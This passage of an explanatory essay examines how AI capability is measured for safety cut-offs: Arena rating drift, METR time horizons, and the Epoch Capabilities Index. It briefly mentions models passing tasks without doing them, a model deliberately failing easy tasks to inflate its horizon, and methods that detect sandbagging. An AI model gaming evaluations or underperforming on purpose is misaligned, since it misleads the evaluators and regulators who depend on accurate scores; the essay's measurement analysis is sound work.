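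This could matter for safety tests in which experts judge whether a model's answers would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. If the experts' expectations rise as they see better models, they may give a new model lower marks than they would have a year earlier, making it seem further from the threshold than it is. Nobody has shown that expert graders drift as Arena's voters did, but evaluators could easily check by mixing old answers in with the new ones and seeing whether the old answers get different marks than before.

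Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction of this kind. For each of 18 frozen models, they estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average decline was 0.19 points a month, and only three still seemed to be getting worse.

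If the fit counts "both are bad" votes as ties, ratings can also move when voters become stricter, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of all votes are decisive, its lead is 83 points. If voters become stricter and only 55% are decisive, its lead shrinks to 64 points. A fit that uses only decisive votes avoids this.

### Freezing the comparison

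A more thorough remedy is to compare every new model with the same set of old ones. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. It uses 20 anchor models, whose win rates range from about 2% to 96%, and keeps each anchor's translations of 70 short texts. A new model translates the same texts, and an AI judge compares each translation with those of all 20 anchors, making 1,400 comparisons.

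They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these results together with the saved results between the anchors. They never put two new models in the same fit, so the arrival of one can't change another's score. If θ is the new model's fitted strength and θ̄ is the average strength in the fit, the score is

10 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − θ̄)</sup>),

which runs from 0 to 10.

This removes most of the drift described above. Every model faces the same opponents and questions and plays the same number of games, so its rating doesn't depend on which other models have joined or left. Advantages may still not add up, and a different set of anchors might have put two models in a different order, but that order won't change over time. The AI judge's standards also won't rise as translations improve, as long as its provider keeps it available and unchanged.

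Judging one model costs about $6.59. The method needs 560,000 comparisons for 400 models, while comparing every pair would take about 5.6 million. Human judges would cost far more, and they could become stricter from one model to the next.

The larger problem with a frozen scale is that it stops distinguishing between models as they improve. The best anchor scores 9.94 out of 10, and a model 200 Elo points stronger would score about 9.98. Pairwise ratings normally have no ceiling, but this one does in practice, because when a model beats all its opponents almost every time, the results give little information about how much stronger it is. Adding stronger anchors would restore the resolution, but Lin and Lensenmayer warn that scores from a new set of anchors are not directly comparable with the old ones. Changing the judge, instructions or software also breaks the comparison. Their judge,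 Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the second-ranked anchor, so it may be favouring its own work, although they report that its verdicts on a sample of the texts were comparable to those of bilingual people.

### Cut-offs set by rank

Some rules use rank instead of ratings, for example by applying to the "top three" models or to "the frontier". Resetting the average rating doesn't change the ranks, because every rating shifts by the same amount. But some model always holds each rank, so a top-three rule covers three models whether none are dangerous or thirty are.

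By August 2024, 80% of the appearances on Arena were by models rated above every model that had been there in May 2023, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu. If ratings had tracked danger, and the best model of May 2023 had been just dangerous enough to need safeguards, a top-three rule would have missed most of the models that needed them 15 months later. A developer could also get a model out of the top three without making it safer, by releasing three slightly better ones.

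Removing a few votes can also change the ranks near the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes swapped first and second place, and removing three changed the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, one of the two leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because the fit gives most weight to results that are unlikely under the fitted ratings.

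By contrast, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of the 3,355 votes to change the leader on MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. They deliberately chose the most influential votes, so their result doesn't mean that random errors would usually change the leader. It does show that first and second place can be so close that a regulator can learn almost nothing from the difference.

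The top-ranked model can also change within days. A Google model took the lead on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. A rule that applied to the leader would have covered three models in eight days.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks with each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. A cautious top-three rule could cover every model whose best possible rank is third or higher, which may be more than three models. This would allow for close results, but the number of models covered would still depend on how close the scores were, not on how many models were dangerous.

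Rank is more useful for deciding what to test first. A team with time to examine only three models can sensibly start with those at the top of a leaderboard for the relevant skill.

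## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

A frozen set of opponents keeps a rating from drifting, but the rating stops being informative once new models beat them all. The time horizon instead measures models against tasks, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person four hours. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

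According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for four hours.

### Timing people and testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, which METR rated at eight hours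 each.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to complete tasks as fast as they could. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

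Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR set a pass mark based on human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often at longer tasks. METR describes this decline with a curve for each model:

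*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. As with Bradley–Terry ratings, the fitted *h* and β are the values that make the actual results most likely. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

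Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 23%.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the task length for any chosen success rate:

*t*<sub>p</sub> = *h* × 2<sup>−ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β</sup>

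For 80%, ln 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of 4 hours, or 48 minutes. The same model would have these horizons at other success rates:

| Predicted success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 99% | 71 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

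The success rate that matters depends on who is using the model. A company that wants to hand over routine work may need 99%, while an attacker who can keep trying may accept 10%. If attempts were independent, seven at that rate would give a better than even chance of at least one success, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

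### Why new models don't move the scale

This is the same curve that Elo ratings use, except that the model is rated against tasks instead of other players. The logarithm of the model's horizon serves as its rating, and the logarithm of the time a task takes people serves as the task's rating. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a model's horizon raises its rating by about 104 Elo points.

Unlike a leaderboard, this method uses people's working times to fix the tasks' ratings before any model is tested. METR also fits each model's curve separately. A new model therefore can't change a task's length or an older model's horizon. The scale also has a true zero, and a regulator could state a cut-off in hours without naming a reference model.

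Some statistical improvements would reduce this independence. METR reanalysed its data in March 2026 and found that using one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than using a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But a shared slope depends on all the models, so adding one can slightly change the horizons of the others.

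Nguyen and Fithian also tried item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty from who passes it. They used human time as a guide to difficulty but adjusted the estimates based on the models' results. This fits the data better still, but again makes each score depend a little on the other models. Anyone using such a fit for a cut-off could avoid that dependence by freezing the slope and the task difficulties.

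### Whose time, and which tasks

The scale would change if METR timed different people. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A model with a five-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore have a horizon of 17 minutes to an hour in maintainer time. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

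METR's task lengths also ignore the time people spent on failed attempts. Apart from the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Leaving out the failures can make a task look shorter than it would be for a typical professional, because slower people are more likely to give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

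According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths in Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, are estimates rather than times recorded from people doing the tasks. METR compared estimates with human times on tasks that had both and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as eight hours could well take two hours or thirty.

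The choice of tasks matters even more. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, after METR added 73 and removed 15. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had completed timed runs of only five of those. METR then tested some older models again:

| Model | Original horizon | Horizon in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
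| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5 would have fallen below a three-hour cut-off under the old version of the test and above it under the new one. Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, so METR had already indicated that shifts this large were possible. But a cut-off in hours still has to specify the version of the test, as does any pass mark that a developer expresses as hours of expert work.

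METR also changed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. On the original tasks, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old scaffold. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old scaffold and 6.0 minutes with the new one. On the new set of tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons with either scaffold.

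Scoring also depends on human judgment, despite the automatic checks. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. METR searches for such cases with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding the score.

### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of more than an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

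Growth then sped up. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the original tasks, it was 165 and 109 days. The choice of tasks therefore affects the trend as well as the individual estimates, but growth sped up in both versions.

Growth rates are generally more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tried many ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

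An error of 2.3 times may be tolerable in a forecast, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, it shifts the date at which models reach a given cut-off by about four months. But whether a particular model has crossed a cut-off depends on the absolute length of its horizon, so the same error could easily change the answer.

### Why Opus 4.6's horizon was so uncertain

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too low, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

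The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval was more than twice the length of the longest task. If a model passes most of the long tasks, its success rate might fall to 50% on tasks slightly longer than those tested or only on much longer ones, and testers can't tell which from the results.

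METR's March 2026 analysis tried other reasonable ways of calculating the same model's horizon:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR had published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
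| Leaving out published tasks and correcting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving the model extra successes on short tasks shortens its 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted slope becomes gentler, which predicts more success on very long tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. A model that carelessly or deliberately failed some easy tasks could therefore have a longer 50% horizon than one that passed them all.

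Random error in METR's estimates of task lengths tends to lengthen the top horizons, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. To correct for this, METR added more random error, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no error. The correction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out that the true reduction was zero or as much as 60%.

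The five machine-learning research problems in the set accounted for almost all of the effect of leaving out published tasks, and for nearly five hours of a twelve-hour horizon. Opus 4.6 did much better on them than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on these problems, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of problem.

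METR had also found a mistake in its calculation. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation penalized steep slopes, which made recent models' 50% horizons up to 20% too long. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes the correction.

Most of these alternatives give shorter horizons, but they do not establish that Opus 4.6 was weaker than METR reported. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts gives a longer one, and all five estimates in the table lie within the original interval, the last one only just. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations.

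By then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the new version as nearly saturated. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, about two weeks after its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

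The new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits well with the earlier estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. At that doubling rate, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. This is some evidence that 12 hours was about right, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

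METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers grade the designs. None of the designs was useful to the researchers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

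Such grades will be hard to turn into a horizon, partly because METR's researchers may become stricter over time, as Arena's voters did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Are longer tasks harder?

The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but there are clear exceptions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, yet can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

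METR's definition of a long task excludes collections of short, independent ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complex system and each repair reveals another fault. Among METR's tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI success fairly well. In the original study, it accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates.

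Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship between a task's difficulty and its length. They found that difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model that improved from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon would therefore have gained much less ability than one that improved from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

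This is a good reason not to treat each doubling as an equal step in ability. It matters less for a cut-off, which needs only the right order. A 10-minute cut-off would be a poor choice, because a small improvement could take a model from well below it to well above it. Cut-offs for today's models would be far above 30 minutes, where the relationship looks better. But Nguyen and Fithian's data ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026, so the data can't show whether difficulty increases as much from a 50-hour task to a 100-hour one as it does from a 5-hour task to a 10-hour one.

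### Beyond tidy software tasks

METR's tasks mostly involve software and come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. A model with a ten-hour horizon on these tasks may have a very different horizon in biology or law. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

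Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a situation that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so messiness seems to delay progress more than stop it.

The gap is much larger in some real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from their scores on an index of many benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The gap was smaller when Naam compared results for the same models, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

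METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, so part of the gap may come from Naam's conversion. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could also explain much of the 33-fold gap. Staff may also give models requests that nobody could complete as written, while METR's checks should keep such requests out of its own tasks. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a one-week horizon shouldn't be taken to mean a model can replace a researcher for a week.

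The benchmark horizon doesn't necessarily exaggerate danger. An intruder trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether each step has worked, much as a model can in METR's tasks. For that kind of attack, a horizon measured on those tasks may be more accurate than one based on office work. We can learn little from either horizon about whether a model can help a novice grow a virus.

### Could growth level off?

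An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On their curve, growth in hours began to slow on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

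Ge and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't like for like. It favours the sigmoid because their fit minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from two to four seconds as much weight as a doubling from one hour to two.

They also propose a reason for a slowdown. In their account, a model's ability is the product of its basic training and its skill at reasoning step by step. Basic training had begun to plateau by late 2024, but rapid gains in reasoning kept the overall trend going. Without another breakthrough, growth would stop when reasoning plateaued too.

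METR argues that the early part of any sigmoid contains almost no information about its ceiling, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Later results support this argument. A sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The leading models released just before and after the supposed turning point in June 2025 had horizons of about 1.6 and 2.3 hours, so the ceiling would be between three and five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours eight months after that date, and by November 2026 models were completing week-long tasks.

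Those results refute that curve, but growth could still level off later. Ge and colleagues did not rule out continued exponential growth, and presented their curve mainly as a warning about how fragile forecasts are. The shape of the growth curve matters for predicting when a model will reach a cut-off, but not for judging whether an existing model has reached it, because METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a horizon.

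### Why saturation is worst for safety

Suppose a developer sets a cut-off of 40 hours. To show that a model is below it, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's horizon. Version 1.1 provides a low upper bound for the GPT-4 of November 2023, estimating its horizon at 3.6 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a best estimate of 12 hours, also well below 40, but its interval extended to 66 hours, so the test couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the cut-off.

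The result for Mythos Preview was weaker still, because "16 hours or more" gives only a lower bound. That is enough to show that a model has passed a cut-off of 10 hours, but a lower bound can't show that a model is below any cut-off. Someone studying the pace of AI progress can still learn a lot from such a result, for instance that growth hasn't stopped, but it is almost no use for showing that a model is safe to release.

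Saturation also first affects the strongest new models, which most need testing. The stronger a model is, the fewer tasks it fails and the wider its interval.

METR can measure longer horizons by adding longer tasks, but timing people on those tasks takes many hours. If three people each attempted 30 new tasks of 40 hours, the work would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human timing in the original study. With tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, it would take about 15,000 hours, and many of the attempts would probably fail. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the hours needed to time people on long enough tasks will double just as fast.

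Estimating the lengths is much cheaper than timing people, and many of METR's newest tasks have estimated lengths. This lets the test measure stronger models, but these tasks lack the timed human work that was supposed to keep the scale fixed. Experts may guess that a task would take a month when a person could do it in a week, and nobody has timed the task to check.

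## Indices that combine many benchmarks into one score

Timing people is the expensive part of measuring a time horizon. Several indices avoid this expense by estimating each task's difficulty from which models can do it. They score models against tasks, as a time horizon does, but their difficulty estimates depend on the models tested, much as a player's rating on a leaderboard depends on the other players. They therefore fall between absolute and relative scales.

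### A contest between a model and a question

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the Elo system to matches between a model and a test case, such as one exam question or one photograph to label, rather than between two models. A correct answer counts as a win for the model, a wrong answer as a win for the test case, and partial marks as partial wins. The Elo formula gives the model's chance of success on each test case.

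All models and test cases started with a rating of 1500, which changed as results came in. A model lost more points for failing an easy question than for failing a hard one.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet, a model from 2012, had a rating of 1586, and the best model, from 2022, had a rating of 2035. The hardest photograph had a rating of 2390, so the best model had about an 11% chance of labelling it correctly. It would need another 1,153 points to have a 99% chance. A leaderboard of chatbots can't measure this kind of distance because it contains only chatbots.

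Used in this way, the Elo formula is the simplest version of item response theory, the family of methods that Nguyen and Fithian tried on METR's tasks. Psychologists usually write it with e instead of 10 as the base. If every AI model answers every question, the formula ranks the models in the same order as their plain scores. It is more useful when models have taken different tests, because it can rank a model that scored 60% on a hard exam above one that scored 80% on an easy exam.

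### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who treat a whole benchmark as a single question and give each benchmark its own slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

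Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the difficulty is 140 and the slope is 0.1. Then α(*C* − *D*) is −1 for a model with a capability of 130, which gives an expected score of 27%, and +1 for a model with a capability of 150, which gives 73%.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

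| | WeirdML (coding) | ARC-AGI (reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply, but only over a short stretch of the scale.

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This took seconds and needed no voters because the scores already existed.

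Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason for the change was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Most pairs of models in such a collection have few tests in common, and some have none. The fit connects them through other models. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the easier one, model B took only the harder one, and model L took both:

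| Model | Easier test | Harder test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken | 130 |
| L | 73% | 27% | 150 |
| B | not taken | 73% | 170 |

If the easier test has a difficulty of 140, A is 10 points below it, at 130, and L is 10 points above it, at 150. L scored 27% on the harder test, so that test is 10 points above L, at 160. B is 10 points above the harder test, at 170, which is 40 points ahead of A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the harder test and 95% for B on the easier one.

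B's place on the scale now depends on L's results. If L's developer had trained it to do well on the easier test and it had scored 88% instead of 73%, L would be at 160, the harder test at 170 and B at 180. B's score would be 10 points higher even though B never took the easier test. With dozens of models linking two benchmarks, one odd result matters much less, so Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

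### Two models that fix the scale

As with Elo, the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

For the public index, Epoch uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If *C* is a model's capability on the original scale, then

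ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*<sub>Sonnet</sub>) / (*C*<sub>GPT-5</sub> − *C*<sub>Sonnet</sub>).

Epoch AI was still using these two values in late 2026. Because the values are fixed, the anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. These margins can be fairly wide. For example, Epoch put o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

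Epoch AI compares the ECI with Elo because neither scale has a maximum. A score on either scale has meaning only in comparison with other scores. But a lead of 100 Elo points means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, while the meaning of an ECI point depends on the test. Ten extra ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

Unlike an Elo rating, an ECI value can be converted into an expected score on any benchmark used to fit the index. A regulator could therefore set the cut-off at the ECI value at which models are expected to score 50% on a particular dangerous-skills test, but running that test would be simpler and more accurate.

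### What moves a model's score

Epoch fits all the data together, so new models and benchmarks can slightly shift the scores of old models even if nobody retests them. New results for the anchors can shift scores more. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data shrank the underlying gap between the two anchors by 5% and left the other estimates unchanged, those 44 points would become 46.3. Fable 5.2 would then score 176 and cross a cut-off of 175, even though the model itself had not changed.

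Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them yet. Near the bottom of a benchmark's scoring range, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to the score.

The top of the curve has the same problem. The probability distribution Epoch uses for scores can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to a model only 46 points above it. The other scores in the fit greatly reduce the effect of this choice, but they may not remove it. The effect is largest for the strongest models, since they get the most perfect scores. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian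 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon after the new method appeared.

For the same reason, the index has a ceiling in practice. Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would have no ECI until someone produced harder tests. New benchmarks can extend the scale while keeping scores comparable with those of older models, which is an advantage over METR's tasks or a frozen set of opponents.

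Developers can also raise a score by training for the benchmarks or by publishing only their best results. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the second problem but not the first. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are.

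### Specialists and dangerous skills

A single capability number works best when models that are good at one thing are good at everything, which is roughly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues found a pattern in the exceptions. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and to fall short on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

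Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious weakness in an index used for danger thresholds. Suppose a model has an ECI of 150, but special training has made it as good at hacking as a typical model with an ECI of 170. On a hacking test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, its ECI predicts a score of 27%, but it would score 73%. A regulator who tested only models with an ECI above 160 would not test this one.

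Epoch partly deals with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general one leaves out, and can cover models that have no general ECI. It is the most relevant of Epoch's indices to a cyber threshold, though it measures performance on benchmarks and not success against defended targets.

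A single scale doesn't capture how safely models behave. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how readily a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model's average across the three could hide a bad result on one of them.

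Working with individual questions has other benefits. Testers learn most about a model from questions it has an even chance of passing, so a computer can choose each question based on the model's answers so far. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. The method also detected simple forms of sandbagging. For example, a model that is trying its best is very unlikely to fail easy questions while passing hard ones.

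### From index points to working hours

An index would be easier to use for safety decisions if its points corresponded to something outside the index. Ho and colleagues tried to convert capability into METR's time horizon. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models that had both numbers and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

The conversion gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's original estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Some of this agreement is expected because newer models score higher on almost everything.

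Epoch found at launch that 5 points on the public scale roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings. Starting from METR's two estimates for GPT-5, that gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of 64 or 99 hours. This is at least plausible, since other recent models could finish tasks lasting a working week, but it extrapolates the rule far beyond the models it was based on. I wouldn't be surprised if it were off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

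*BRIDGE* (2026) links its difficulty scale directly to the time people need to complete tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Researchers can then estimate how long people would take on a new benchmark without timing anyone. This would save METR thousands of hours, but it assumes that the relationship holds for longer tasks, which researchers could check only by timing more people.

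### Did progress speed up?

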